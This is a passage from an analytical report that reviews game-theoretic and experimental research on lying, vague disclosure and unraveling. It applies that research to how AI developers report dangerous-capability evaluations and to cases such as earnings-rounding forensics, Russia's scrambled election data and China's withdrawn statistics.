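Lyon and Maxwell's firm can hide results but can't publish false ones, whereas *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) allows lying. Its sender knows a number between 0 and 1, such as the quality of a product, and always wants the reader to think it is high. The sender can make any claim about the number, precise or vague. The reader can inspect a claim, at a cost *c*, to find out whether it is true. An inspection that exposes a lie doesn't reveal the true number.

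The model has no fines, so a liar's only punishment is what the reader believes after an inspection. In one of Sadakane and Tam's examples, all numbers are equally likely and an inspection costs about 0.087. Senders above 0.5 truthfully claim to be "at least 0.5", and senders below 0.25 falsely make the same claim. Senders between 0.25 and 0.5 truthfully give that range.

One in three high claims is a lie. If the reader doesn't inspect a high claim, the best estimate of the number is 0.54. An inspection raises the estimate to 0.75 if the claim is true and lowers it to 0.125 if it is false. A middle sender who tells the truth gets an estimate of 0.375. If senders care only about their average estimate, the reader inspects 40% of high claims, so lying also gives an average estimate of 0.375. A middle sender gains nothing by exaggerating, because if an inspection exposed the lie, the reader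 would mistake that sender for one of the worst.

The best equilibrium for the reader has the same three groups, but the high senders now state their exact numbers and each low sender imitates a high sender. The middle senders all make the same vague but true claim, which the reader never inspects. Fewer than a tenth of all senders lie, whatever an inspection costs.

The reader accepts vagueness in the middle because the differences there are too small to be worth the cost of checking. Suppose the middle group covers a range of length *L*. Treating all its members as average contributes *L*³/12 to the reader's expected loss, measured in squared error. Every sender outside the group costs the reader *c*, since the reader either inspects or accepts an equally costly risk of error. The total loss is

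*L*³/12 + *c*(1 − *L*)

For each unit of added length, widening the range slightly adds *L*²/4 to the loss from error and saves *c* in inspection costs, so the best length is *L* = 2√*c*. If an inspection costs 0.01, the best range has a length of 0.2 and the total loss is about 0.0087, compared with about 0.083 for a reader who ignored all claims.

A more informative inspection would leave the reader worse off. If it revealed the exact number, a middle sender caught exaggerating would no longer look like one of the worst. Exaggeration would then carry no risk, so claims would become uninformative and the reader would have to inspect everybody, for a loss of 0.01.

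Vague claims can also help by sometimes making an inspection worthwhile when exact figures would not. Sadakane and Tam give an example with three possible numbers: 0 (with a probability of 80%), 0.8 (10%) and 1 (10%). An inspection costs 0.2025. Checking a claim of exactly 0.8 would be worth at most 0.16, so the reader would never do it, and senders with 0 could safely make the same claim. If senders with 0.8 and 1 both claim "0.8 or 1", the average honest sender is further from 0, and an inspection is just worth its cost. The reader's loss falls slightly, from 0.085 to 0.083.

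On the 200-question biology test, readers would lose little information from a band of "10 to 20%", because they would probably treat every score in it alike. They would lose more from a band of "40 to 50%", which could hide a score one question short of the threshold.

### Does better detection reduce lying?

Psychologists have developed a lie-detection method, the Verifiability Approach, based on people's choice between detail and vagueness. Detailed stories are more convincing but easier to check, so liars tend to offer fewer checkable details than truth-tellers. Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2022), in *Lie Detection*, cite a review in which examiners using this approach judged correctly about 70% of the time, compared with about 54% for those using facial expressions and other non-verbal signs.

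Ioannidis and colleagues model a judge and a suspect. The suspect knows whether he is guilty and gives either a precise or a vague statement. The judge can convict, acquit or first pay for a check, and the check is more reliable when the statement is precise. The model assumes that innocent suspects always give precise statements. A vague statement can then come only from a guilty suspect, so the judge convicts at once.

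A guilty suspect who invents a precise story bears a cost λ, for the mental effort, and an extra penalty π if the judge convicts after a check contradicts the story. Both are measured against the benefit of acquittal. If ρ is the probability that a check gives the right answer, the threat of a check stops guilty suspects from always lying when

λ > 1 − ρ(1 + π)

Suppose half of all suspects are innocent, wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals are equally bad, and a check and an invented story each cost 0.1. The table applies the model's formulas to four combinations of accuracy and penalty.

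| Accuracy of a check | Extra penalty | Guilty suspects who lie | Precise statements the judge checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 0.25 | 43% | 90% |
| 80% | 1 | 43% | 56% |
| 90% | 0.25 | 25% | 80% |

The first increase in the penalty satisfies the condition and more than halves lying. Quadrupling the penalty after that has no effect on lying, because the judge responds by checking less. Guilty suspects lie just often enough to make a check barely worthwhile for the judge. That rate depends on the accuracy and cost of a check, not on the penalty.

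Greater accuracy reduces lying, but the guilty suspects who stop lying become vague instead. Vague statements rise from 57% to 75% of guilty suspects' statements. The judge benefits from this only because a vague statement amounts to an admission. An earlier version of the model also let innocent suspects be vague, and it had additional equilibria in which everyone was vague. Ioannidis and colleagues consider these implausible on standard game-theoretic grounds, but it would be a more serious problem if innocent parties had an independent reason to be vague. If good and bad reporters both have such reasons, readers can't infer guilt from vagueness alone.

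Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, reach the opposite conclusion about lying, that the sender lies more often as detection improves. The main reason is that the sender commits to a rule for what to say before learning the facts and can't depart from it. Another reason is that the sender minds being exposed only because it affects what the reader then believes.

In Min and Ederer's example, politicians always want war, while voters want it only when it would be good. Suppose a war would be good in a third of cases, and voters support one if it is at least 50% likely to be good. Without fact-checking, the politicians do best by calling every good war good and half of the bad ones good too. When voters hear "war is good", there is then a 50% chance that it is true, which is just enough to win their support.

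If fact-checkers flag a quarter of lies, unflagged claims become more credible, so politicians can lie about two-thirds of bad wars before voters stop supporting them. If fact-checkers flag half of all lies, politicians can lie about every bad war. In both cases, politicians tell unflagged lies about half of all bad wars, so voters are no better off than before.

Only detection above a certain rate helps the voters. If μ is the initial chance that the war is good and *t* is the chance voters require, that rate is

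1 − μ(1 − *t*) / [*t*(1 − μ)]

which is 50% in this example. Above it, the politicians also start to lie about good wars. With 75% detection, they would call just over half of good wars bad, because a flag on that lie would tell voters that the war was good. Voters still gain overall, since detection is now too strong for the politicians to offset completely.

Min and Ederer also examine weaker commitment, where the sender's rule binds only some of the time. In the same example, if the rule binds a third of the time, raising detection from just below 25% to just above makes voters worse off. They contrast their main finding with a model by Dziuda and Salas, in which the sender cannot commit to a rule and detection reduces lying.

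Evidence from real politicians fits this version of Min and Ederer's model less well than the others. *Fact-Checking Politicians* (Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio, 2026) combines a comparison over time with a randomised experiment run with a fact-checking organisation. After being fact-checked, politicians made fewer incorrect statements for several weeks, but they did not make more correct ones. They tended instead to say nothing or to make claims that nobody could verify. Guilty suspects behave in much the same way in the model by Ioannidis and colleagues, except that voters don't automatically treat a vague politician as guilty.

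### Which assumptions fit an AI developer

Scrutiny most reliably leads a firm to report honestly when readers are confident that the firm knows its results. An AI developer that has run a dangerous capability evaluation knows the score, but outsiders often can't tell whether it ran the evaluation, and their uncertainty makes silence useful to the developer. It can withhold the result of a new test it ran privately without raising much suspicion, but would find that hard to do with a test whose results it has always published.

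A firm's response also depends on whether penalties fall on claims or on silence. Forensic tests mainly threaten developers that publish figures, so in this respect a developer resembles the firm in Lyon and Maxwell's model. But the model leaves out the option of making a favourable claim in less detail. It treats α, the chance of discovery and punishment, as fixed, whereas a developer can lower it by publishing a band or a verdict, which gives outsiders less to test.

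This could make coarsening more attractive than silence. In the worked example with *r* = 0.8, an expected penalty of 1 made the firm switch from greenwash to silence. If vaguer wording reduced the expected penalty to 0.2, and investors gave the vaguer claim the same credit, greenwash would be worth about 1.47. Silence would be worth 1.33 if investors expected firms with mixed results to choose greenwash, so the firm would return to greenwash. But investors might give a vague claim less credit, which would reduce or remove the advantage.

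A developer with reassuring results may still have safety reasons to withhold details, so readers can't safely treat its vagueness as an admission, the way the judge treats a suspect's. Sadakane and Tam's model fits better in that many forensic tests expose a false figure without revealing the true one. It fits worse in that its reader can check any claim by spending resources, while outsiders often can't check a developer's private test no matter what they spend.

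Min and Ederer's prediction of more lying seems to apply least. A developer can announce a reporting policy before it tests a model, but this is at most a partial commitment because the developer usually writes the policy itself and can revise it. A developer would also have much more to lose from an exposed lie than the politicians in their example, who suffer only a change in what voters believe about the war.

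If Lyon and Maxwell's assumptions fit best, developers are most tempted to say less when readers already trust them, their results are mixed, and readers aren't sure which tests they ran. A developer would gain more from full disclosure if readers already expected its models to be dangerous. OpenAI's announcement about Astra's cyber capabilities is consistent with that prediction, but a developer that was simply being candid would have made the same announcement.

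## Do readers treat vague reports as bad news?

A vague report helps a developer only if readers think its result is better than it is. A well-known argument in economics implies that rational readers never will. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and anyone can check a label afterwards at no cost. If a label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers should conclude that a box with no label is empty.

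Economists call this result "unraveling". *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) credits it to Grossman, to an earlier paper by Grossman and Hart, and to Paul Milgrom, who published a version in 1981.

### How a band unravels

On the 200-question biology test, a lower score is better news. The band "40 to 50%" covers scores from 80 to 99. Suppose these scores are all equally likely, and readers first assume that a developer reporting the band has the average score, 89.5. Any developer with a lower score then looks worse than it is and gains by publishing its exact score. Once those developers do so, only those with higher scores still report the band, so readers raise their estimate and more developers publish their exact scores.

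| Scores still reported as "40 to 50%" | Readers' estimate | Scores whose developers gain by publishing them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 to 99 | 89.5 | 80 to 89 |
| 90 to 99 | 94.5 | 90 to 94 |
| 95 to 99 | 97 | 95 and 96 |
| 97 to 99 | 98 | 97 |
| 98 and 99 | 98.5 | 98 |
| 99 | 99 | None |

The developer with a score of 97 publishes it in the fourth round. Readers who can follow the argument to its end don't need to wait for the rounds. From the start, they treat both "40 to 50%" and "below the threshold" as a score of 99, and silence as 200.

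### What breaks the chain

Unraveling stops early if exact disclosure hurts the developer. Suppose publishing the exact score does as much damage to a developer as three extra correct answers would, perhaps because the details could help somebody cause harm. Developers with 93 or more then report only the band, and readers estimate their score at 96. The developer with 97 looks slightly safer than it is, even to rational readers.

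*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) repeats the standard result that a fixed cost of disclosure rules out full disclosure. The developer with the worst score gains nothing from precision, so any such cost will deter it. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) adds that full disclosure is still possible if costs vary and never exceed what the reporter gains by disclosing.

The chain also breaks when readers doubt that the reporter has the information, as they did with the silent firms in Lyon and Maxwell's model. This doubt protects a developer that omits a result, but not one that publishes a band such as "40 to 50%", because that developer has evidently run the test. How readers interpret an omission depends on whether they suspect it. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) defines a "naive belief" as the belief a reader would form by assuming that the sender had disclosed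 the outcome of every experiment it ran.

Grossman's argument also depends on claims being checkable by a third party. A doctor can prove where he studied but not that he is "the best ulcer doctor in the world". If outsiders can't check a private biology test, readers may also doubt a developer's exact score of 80 correct answers, so the developer has less reason to report it instead of the band.

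Verdicts have a further advantage when readers face only a few choices. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) cites earlier studies showing that a sender can sometimes withhold information in such cases. If a reader only wants to know whether the developer's policy requires extra safeguards, "below the threshold" is enough. That reader responds the same way to a developer with 20 correct answers as to one with 97, so neither developer gains by disclosing more.

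All of these exceptions can arise with rational readers. Experiments can test the remaining one, that readers may not infer bad news from a vague report.

### Silence in the laboratory

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a simple game between a sender with private information and a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly predicted how much the senders withheld.

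Deversi and colleagues ran a similar game with 158 people in Munich. In each of 15 rounds, a sender saw a number from 0 to 5 and a receiver tried to guess it. Senders earned more from high guesses, and receivers from accurate ones. Half of the participants played a version in which the sender could only disclose the exact number or stay silent. Senders with 3, 4 or 5 disclosed more than 80% of the time, and those with 0 or 1 almost never did. When senders were silent, the true number averaged about 1.25, but receivers guessed about 1.65. Receivers treated silence as bad news, since they guessed below the 2.5 average of all six numbers, but they still guessed too high.

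Some earlier experiments found full unraveling after enough repetition. Deversi and colleagues point out that those games had several receivers and used auctions, which could have produced the same behaviour for other reasons.

### Who falls for vague messages

The other participants in Munich played the version with intervals. After the first five rounds, senders with a 2 most often said "2 to 5". A sophisticated receiver should read this as 2, for the same reason that "at least six apples" should be read as six. A naive receiver takes the middle of the range, 3.5. Guesses clustered at these two points. On average, receivers guessed a quarter of the way up the interval, while the true number was 13% of the way up.

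Deversi and colleagues classed 57% of receivers in the whole experiment as sophisticated and the rest as naive. The naive group included anyone who guessed the middle of the range in at least 15% of the rounds without an exact number, so some of its members made this mistake only occasionally.

Receivers guessed more accurately with experience. They learned the true number after every round, and their average guess fell from 32% of the way up the interval in the first five rounds to 19% in the last five, though they were still overestimating at the end.

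Banning vague messages also helped naive receivers, reducing their average error by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, even though it made senders disclose less often (52% of the time, against 75% without the ban). The ban had no statistically significant effect on sophisticated receivers, or on all receivers together. The overall improvement became significant only when Deversi and colleagues excluded the 30% of rounds in which senders departed from the model's predicted strategy. They chose this test after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the result for naive receivers.

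*Hiding an Inconvenient Truth* (Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, 2010) let senders lie as well. Ninety-six participants at Tilburg University played 21 rounds in pairs, as a leader and a follower who could each contribute to a shared project. Only the leader knew whether the project's value was low, intermediate or high. At the intermediate value, both players earned 90 points if both contributed and 40 if neither did, but a player who let the other contribute alone earned 100. The leader therefore had reason to contribute and to hide that the value was intermediate, because a follower who knew would be tempted to let the leader contribute alone.

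In one version, the leader had to send a message naming a single value. In another, the leader could also name several values or send a blank message. (A third version had no messages.) These are the messages leaders sent when the value was intermediate:

| Leader's message | Only precise messages allowed | Vague messages also allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Intermediate" (true) | 28% | 28% |
| "High" or "low" (false) | 72% | 32% |
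| "Intermediate or high" | Not available | 12% |
| Blank | Not available | 18% |
| Other vague messages, some possibly false | Not available | 10% |

Leaders replaced lies with vague messages and told the plain truth as often as before. When the value was high, they usually said so exactly, so a vague message should have raised suspicion that the value was not high. Of the 15 times that leaders who contributed said "intermediate or high," the value was high only twice.

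Followers didn't discount these messages. When the leader contributed, followers did too 71% of the time if the message was "intermediate or high", 79% if it was blank and 87% if it was "high", and the differences were not statistically significant. But followers in this version also contributed 74% of the time when the leader said the value was intermediate, compared with 33% when leaders could send only precise messages. Serra-Garcia and colleagues suggest that followers may have paid less attention to messages when more kinds were available, and relied on what the leader did.

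Trusting a blank message was not much of a mistake, since a follower did very slightly better by contributing after one than by not contributing, on the probabilities that Serra-Garcia and colleagues calculated. Followers clearly erred when they trusted the message "intermediate or high", but that result rests on 15 cases.

### Why people prefer vagueness to a profitable lie

Many leaders in Tilburg stopped lying when vague messages became available, though they could have continued. Sun and Papadokonstantaki (2023), in *Lying Aversion and Vague Communication*, examined why in an online experiment with 231 students. Each student saw a random number from 1 to 10, was asked to report it, and received half the reported number in dollars. In one task, students had to report a single number. In the other, they could report several, and a computer picked one to set the payment. Students didn't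 have to persuade anyone, so a student who cared only about money would always report 10.

For 97 of the students, the experimenters could see the true number but not who had reported it. Among them, 43% lied when they had to give one number and 31% when they could be vague. Sixteen students lied only when they had to give one number, and four lied only when they could be vague. Fifteen of the sixteen had falsely claimed a 10, and their vague, truthful messages paid less on average. Luck contributed to some of these differences, because the sixteen had drawn higher numbers in the task where they told the truth. Across the whole group, though, draws in the two tasks were similar.

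Students who were truthful in both tasks also used vagueness to earn more. When they could name several numbers, their reports averaged about two points above the numbers they had drawn. A student who had drawn a 4 could report "4 or 10", which was true and paid the same as a 7.

About three-quarters of students gave vague reports when the experimenter knew who they were, compared with about half of anonymous students. Identifiable students also named more numbers and more often chose an unbroken range, such as "7 to 10", over a conspicuous pair, such as "4 or 10". Sun and Papadokonstantaki conclude that people want both to be honest and to look honest. If staff at an AI developer feel the same way, scrutiny that attaches names to figures could discourage false figures and encourage ranges.

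### Readers of model reports

Expert critics of AI developers resemble the sophisticated receivers in these experiments, and many customers and journalists probably resemble the naive ones. In theory, the experts' scepticism could protect everyone by removing the incentive to be vague. This works to some extent when a reporter must choose between an exact figure and silence. In the model used by Deversi and colleagues, if fewer than a quarter of receivers are naive, only senders with a 0 stay silent. If more than three-quarters are naive, senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent too. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) similarly finds that a firm is less likely to disclose a product's drawbacks when more of its customers are unaware that there might be any.

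Sceptical receivers protect naive ones much less when senders can make vague claims. In the same model, a sender with a 2 does best by saying "2 to 5", however few receivers are naive. Sophisticated receivers read this as 2, which they would have believed anyway, so the sender loses nothing with them and still gains with the naive ones.

The developer with 97 correct answers is in nearly the same position. If it reports "below the threshold", the most sceptical readers assume 99, and naive readers who take the middle of the range assume 49.5. If all readers matter equally to the developer, this report gives a better average impression than the exact score once more than about 4% of readers are naive. "No more than 97" would be better still, because the most sceptical readers would then assume the true score.

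If a regulator can delay a release, the developer may care mostly about how the regulator reads its report, even if thousands of customers read it too. Experts can also publish their inferences, which receivers in the experiments could not do. If journalists report that "below the threshold" might mean 99, naive readers may stop assuming it means 49.5.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that an unsophisticated reader can sometimes rely on competing sources if their interests are sufficiently opposed, though competition is not enough in general. Critics and rival developers have opposed interests, but they seldom have the records of a private test, so they can point out that a verdict is vague but usually cannot supply the missing score.

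Readers of model reports also lack the feedback that made receivers in Munich more sceptical. They rarely learn the score behind a band unless the test is public and someone else runs it on the same model.

None of these experiments used model reports or their actual readers. Some evidence on software developers' disclosures comes from Steam, an online video game shop that requires developers to disclose their use of generative AI. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) found that players compared these disclosures with what they saw in the games. Developers who admitted to AI-generated sound, for example, got no credit for partial openness if players could see signs of AI in the artwork. Players could check a disclosure by playing the game, but an AI developer's customers usually can't check a verdict on a private test.

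## Have organisations reported less after statistical tests exposed them?

Russia's election commission is the clearest example of an organisation that obstructed statistical tests after they embarrassed it. China's statistics bureau has stopped publishing figures that contradicted each other, but it did so when the economy was slowing, so it may have wanted to hide bad news instead. A forensic test of company earnings led to investigations and fines, but the research on it doesn't show that companies then reported less detail.

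It is hard to establish in any of these cases that a statistical test caused the organisation to report less. This requires showing that the organisation removed detail the test needed, that it did so after the test became known, and that the test explains the timing better than bad news, cost or a change of definitions.

### Missing fours in company earnings

American companies report earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares) to the nearest cent. Baruch College's *Don't Fear the Four* explains that this rounding tempts managers to find another tenth of a cent, because raising earnings from 13.4 to 13.5 cents raises the published figure from 13 to 14.

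Rounding hides that tenth of a cent, but companies also publish their income and number of shares, so outsiders can divide one by the other. A company with an income of $6.72 million and 50 million shares earned 13.44 cents a share, so the digit after the decimal point is a 4. Across many companies, each digit should appear in that place about 10% of the time.

*Quadrophobia* (Grundfest and Malenko, 2009) showed that when companies' earnings per share are calculated to a tenth of a cent, the final digit is a four too rarely. Its first sample covered 22,460 companies from 1980 to 2006, according to The Stanford Daily. A later version used 951,612 quarterly reports from 25,189 companies up to 2013, according to the insurance broker Woodruff Sawyer.

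The shortage of fours is modest. A regression in the *Online Appendix for “Quadrophobia”*, covering 265,155 profitable quarters at companies that analysts followed, implies that a typical company had about an 8.2% chance of a four in the tenths-of-a-cent digit. The pattern reverses in quarters when companies lose money, with fours appearing 10.3% of the time and fives 9.6%. This is expected if managers care about rounding, because a loss of 13.4 cents rounds to 13, which looks better than a loss of 13.5 cents rounded to 14.

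Managers seem to find the extra tenth of a cent in short-term accounting items, such as the value of unpaid bills. The appendix reports no link between missing fours and real changes to the business, such as discounts or cuts in research spending. Such changes would be hard to arrange in the short time between calculating the quarter's earnings and announcing them.

In the journal version, Malenko, Grundfest and Shen (2022) found that a history without fours predicts later corrections to a company's accounts, lawsuits by shareholders and action by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The shortage of fours is greatest when rounding up lets a company meet analysts' forecasts. But the test is weak evidence about a single company. The appendix's measure flags any company with no fours in its previous four profitable quarters, and a company that never manages its earnings would have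 about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of being flagged.

Coarse data already limited this research. Many companies also announce "pro forma" earnings, which leave out costs they consider unusual, and Malenko and colleagues concluded that managers mostly target this figure. The database they used gives it only to the nearest cent, so they couldn't check it for missing fours. Instead, they relied on the indirect evidence that fours in official earnings were less scarce in quarters when unusual costs made the two figures differ.

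Regulators took up the idea. Howard Scheck, a former chief accountant in the SEC's enforcement division, wrote that a 2014 version of the paper had prompted investigations into improper rounding. In September 2020 the SEC (2020) announced the first cases from its "EPS Initiative", which uses data analysis to look for suspicious earnings. Interface, a carpet manufacturer, agreed to pay $5 million, and Fulton Financial, a bank, agreed to pay $1.5 million.

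Covington's *SEC Targets Small Accounting Adjustments in First Enforcement Actions* (2020), a law firm's summary, reports that the SEC found Interface had made "unsupported, manual adjustments" in five consecutive quarters. Fulton was late in reversing an allowance, and the reversal raised its earnings by one cent a share. The SEC didn't find that Fulton had committed fraud, and Fulton neither admitted nor denied the findings.

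Both cases concerned what the companies did to their accounts before rounding. Neither the cases nor the research on missing fours, which measures digits rather than changes in precision, shows that other companies responded by publishing less precise income figures. Showing this would require comparing the precision of companies' published income and share counts before and after 2009, or before and after the SEC's investigations became known.

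A company could hide the digit by rounding its income more heavily. The table shows the effect for a company with 50 million shares.

| Income rounded to the nearest | Largest error in earnings per share | How often the digit changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 0.001 cents | About 1% of the time |
| $10,000 | 0.01 cents | About 10% |
| $100,000 | 0.1 cents | About half |

In the last row, the calculated earnings can only be 13.0, 13.2, 13.4 and so on, so a reader who sees 13.4 can't tell whether the true digit was a 3 or a 4. Large companies can lose the digit without trying to hide anything. A company with 500 million shares that reports income in whole millions has the same 0.1 cent error.

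Even this rounding wouldn't always defeat a study of many companies. With 50 million shares, earnings reach 13.5 cents a share at an income of $6.75 million, which is also where the rounded income changes from $6.7 million to $6.8 million. Outsiders could therefore still look for a shortage of results just below 13.5 cents. With 60 million shares, a published income of $8.1 million covers everything from 13.42 to 13.58 cents, so outsiders couldn't tell which side of 13.5 cents the result was on, as with a band that straddles a threshold.

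### Scrambled election results in Russia

Russia's Central Election Commission began publishing results for individual polling stations in the early 2000s, and analysts used them to look for fraud. In one test, they plot each party's votes against turnout. Stuffing a ballot box raises both turnout and the favoured party's share, so suspicious polling stations lie away from the main cluster, towards high values of both. In another test, they look for too many results at whole percentages, which can appear when officials choose a percentage first and invent votes to match it.

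According to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, the physicist Sergey Shpilkin became known in 2012 for such an analysis of the 2011 parliamentary election, and found similar levels of fraud in 2016 and 2018. The commission then made its data harder to collect. *Unum facit, aliud vastat* (2021), a technical note by a different analyst, Alexander Shpilkin, sets out the sequence of events.

After elections for regional governors in 2018, people discovered that the public website still held the original versions of records that officials had since changed. Within days, the site began blocking any URL that contained the word "version". In December 2019 the commission dropped automated access from its publication rules, and it soon added a CAPTCHA. In 2020 it limited each IP address to about 100 requests an hour. At that rate, downloading the nearly 3,000 summary reports for a federal election takes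 about 30 hours, and visiting the pages of all 98,000 polling stations about 41 days.

Shortly before the September 2021 parliamentary election, the commission also removed the provision in its rules that let users search and copy data, and required "protection" from automated tools. On the last day of voting, analysts found that the site scrambled its figures. The results looked normal on screen, but anybody who copied them got gibberish or wrong numbers. Each page's code contained more false numbers and misplaced table cells.

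Ordinary visitors still had to see the right figures, so each page also contained the instructions for unscrambling them. Alexander Shpilkin worked out those instructions and published a program that followed them without a browser. Yapparova (2021) reported in *‘Electronic voting must die’*, for the news site Meduza, that someone else had posted a script that repaired each page as it loaded.

The scrambling caused little delay. Sergey Shpilkin published an analysis on 21 September, two days after voting ended. The version translated in Shpilkin (2021), *2021 State Duma elections*, covers 96,840 polling stations with almost 99% of registered voters. At the stations that looked genuine, average turnout was 38%, compared with 52% officially, and the ruling party, United Russia, won 31 to 33%, compared with nearly 50% officially.

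The evidence of intent is unusually good here. Scrambling figures that the site sends anyway only hinders people who want to copy them, and the commission had just rewritten its rules to discourage copying. A limit on requests might protect a busy website from overload, but scrambling can't. Sergey Shpilkin told Yapparova that officials wanted to delay independent analysis so that the first reports would make the ruling party look strong. This is an outsider's guess, but the scrambling was easy to undo, which fits a motive of delay.

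Scrambling left every figure on the screen, so it isn't coarsening in the strict sense. Online voting did coarsen the results. In 2021 voters in Moscow and six other places could vote online, and for these votes the commission published only party totals and a turnout figure, not the results by polling station that the tests compare. Sergey Shpilkin complained that nobody could investigate "a million votes piled up in one heap". In eight of Moscow's fifteen districts, opposition candidates led in the early results but lost to United Russia candidates.

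There is less evidence that officials adopted electronic voting to avoid these tests. They presented it as a way to reduce the risk of COVID-19, and it has obvious attractions for voters. It would have the same effect on testing whatever their motive.

Election counts can still be tested statistically when observers collect their own records. In *Dual approach to proving electoral fraud via statistics and forensics*, Podlazov and Makarov (2025) studied nine polling stations in a September 2024 local election in Vlasikha, a closed military town near Moscow, where observers had recorded the order in which officials read out the votes. At several stations, an ordinary mixture of votes gave way to long runs of identical ballots, as if somebody had added a prepared stack. At five of the nine, the probability of such patterns arising by chance was less than one in a billion.

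Photographs and videos also showed tampering with the bags that held ballots overnight at seven stations. The statistical and physical evidence agreed at eight of the nine stations, including one that appeared honest. Makarov was a member of the town's election commission and reported the alleged crimes to the police, so he wasn't a detached observer, but others can check the recordings.

Officials at three stations deliberately mixed the ballots before counting them. This didn't change the totals, but it destroyed the order of the votes, which broke up the runs and weakened the test. Podlazov and Makarov had even less to examine for the electronic votes, about 42% of the valid ballots, because they had no record of how the system counted them. The electronic results favoured United Russia less than most of the paper results did, so the lack of detail is not itself a sign of fraud.

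### Contradictory statistics in China

*Understanding PRC Investment Statistics* (Holz, 2020) examined figures that China's National Bureau of Statistics stopped publishing after the figures had revealed problems. Some of the tests needed only subtraction. For example, in 2007 the value added (output minus purchases from others) of larger industrial companies was 10% higher than that of all industrial companies, which is possible only if the smaller companies' combined value added was negative.

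From 2008 the bureau published only growth rates for the larger companies, and it never returned to amounts. This hid the contradiction, because a part can grow by 12% while the whole grows by 10%, but it can't be 110 when the whole is 100.

A similar change followed in 2018 for fixed asset investment, spending on things like buildings and machinery. Local officials had reason to exaggerate it because rapid growth helped their careers. In one county, the bureau found that 13 companies had reported 210 million yuan of completed investment when the true figure was 20 million. In 2018 the bureau's new enforcement office reported falsification at 2,775 investment projects.

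The scale of the problem was visible in the published amounts. Liaoning province's investment figure for 2016 was 37% of its 2015 figure. In 2017, Shanxi's fell to 43% of the previous year's and Gansu's to 60%. Either investment had collapsed or the earlier figures had been far too high. Holz notes that several provinces either admitted falsification or reported much lower numbers.

Readers could also compare the amounts with the official growth rates. In August 2018 the financial site investingLive (2018) summarised a South China Morning Post article about how the bureau often reported positive growth when the amounts in yuan had fallen. The growth rate and the amounts can both be correct if the bureau has since lowered the previous year's figure. For example, if it first reported investment of 100 for last year and now reports 95 for this year, an official growth rate of 3% implies that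 it has revised last year's figure to about 92.

Holz used this method on the national total and found that the bureau had implicitly cut its 2017 figure by 4.9%. Nobody could do the same for a province or an industry, because the bureau published only growth rates for those from the 2018 data onwards. According to *China's economy probably shrank in 2020*, an article on the website of the trade association WITA, the same check on the national figures for 2020 implied that 4.9 trillion yuan of the previous year's investment was missing from the figures. The article adds that monthly totals had also disappeared from the bureau's website.

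Holz concludes that the bureau removes data "that reveal the poor quality of PRC statistics". But he also notes that it did so when the figures should have shown sharp slowdowns, in industry during the 2008 financial crisis and in investment in 2018. The timing is therefore also consistent with a wish to hide the slowdowns themselves.

The second change also had a defensible technical reason. In 2018 the bureau raised the minimum size of project it counted from 5 million to 50 million yuan, so amounts from before and after were not comparable. Growth rates adjusted for the change are useful in that case. Still, the bureau could have published the amounts alongside the growth rates, as it did for the national total. It could also have revised the old amounts, as it regularly does for a different measure of investment in the national accounts.

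The evidence for coarsening is strong in both cases, since the amounts disappeared. The evidence that embarrassment over contradictions caused it is weaker, and rests mainly on the bureau's withdrawal of the same figures that had exposed the problem.

Youth unemployment is a different case because no forensic test had shown the figure to be wrong. In 2023 the rate reached 21.3%, and the bureau stopped publishing it, saying that it needed to adjust the measurement. Gordon (2025), in *China's economic data is famously unreliable*, recounts that the series returned a few months later, several points lower, because it now excluded students. This made later months hard to compare with the peak. The figure was unwelcome, which is enough to explain the suspension.

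Some other discontinued series raise the same difficulty. Slashdot's *The Growing Problem With China's Unreliable Numbers*, a summary of a Financial Times report, mentions a price series that ended in 2021 and a land sales series that ended in 2023. The land sales series ended during a long fall in property investment.

### Companies that keep quiet about the environment

Companies sometimes say little even about good environmental performance, a practice known as greenhushing. They may fear that publicity will attract critics who find something wrong. Up to a quarter of firms do this, according to a study reported in the newsletter Callaway Climate Insights.

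*Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* (2026) models how firms decide how much to publicise their environmental efforts, and tests the model on 1,512 large listed companies. In the model, some firms manage their environmental effects well and others badly, and outsiders can't tell which is which. The more a firm publicises its efforts, the more likely outsiders are to investigate it. Firms that manage their effects well usually pass an investigation, and the others pass less often.

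Suppose a well-run firm passes an investigation 80% of the time and a badly run one 40%. If outsiders initially think there is a 30% chance that a firm is well run, and it is, an investigation raises their belief to 39.4% on average, so the firm gains 9.4 points from publicity. If they start at 80%, the average gain is only 2.5 points, and if they start at 5%, it is about 3. Firms in the middle therefore publicise the most, and plotting publicity against outsiders' initial belief gives an inverted U.

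Fear matters less in this model than the paper's title suggests. On average, a well-run firm never loses from an investigation, whatever its reputation. A well-run firm with a good reputation publicises less because it has less to gain and publicity is costly.

To test the prediction, the study gave each company two scores between 0 and 1 for each year from 2003 to 2022. The internal score covers actions such as having a policy to reduce pollution, and the external score covers actions such as reporting on greenhouse gases or endorsing the UN Global Compact. If companies greenhush, then as the internal score increases, the external score should rise at first and then fall.

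The results depend on the statistical method. When the study divided companies into ten groups by internal score, the external score kept rising through all ten, though more slowly towards the top. An inverted U appeared only when the study controlled for each company's external score in the previous year. When the study instead fitted a curve, the external score peaked at an internal score of about 0.80 in the simpler versions. The peak fell to 0.72 when the study compared each company with itself over time, and to 0.45 when it also controlled for the previous year's external score. These differences matter because the average internal score was 0.41, which is just below the lowest of these peaks but far below the other two.

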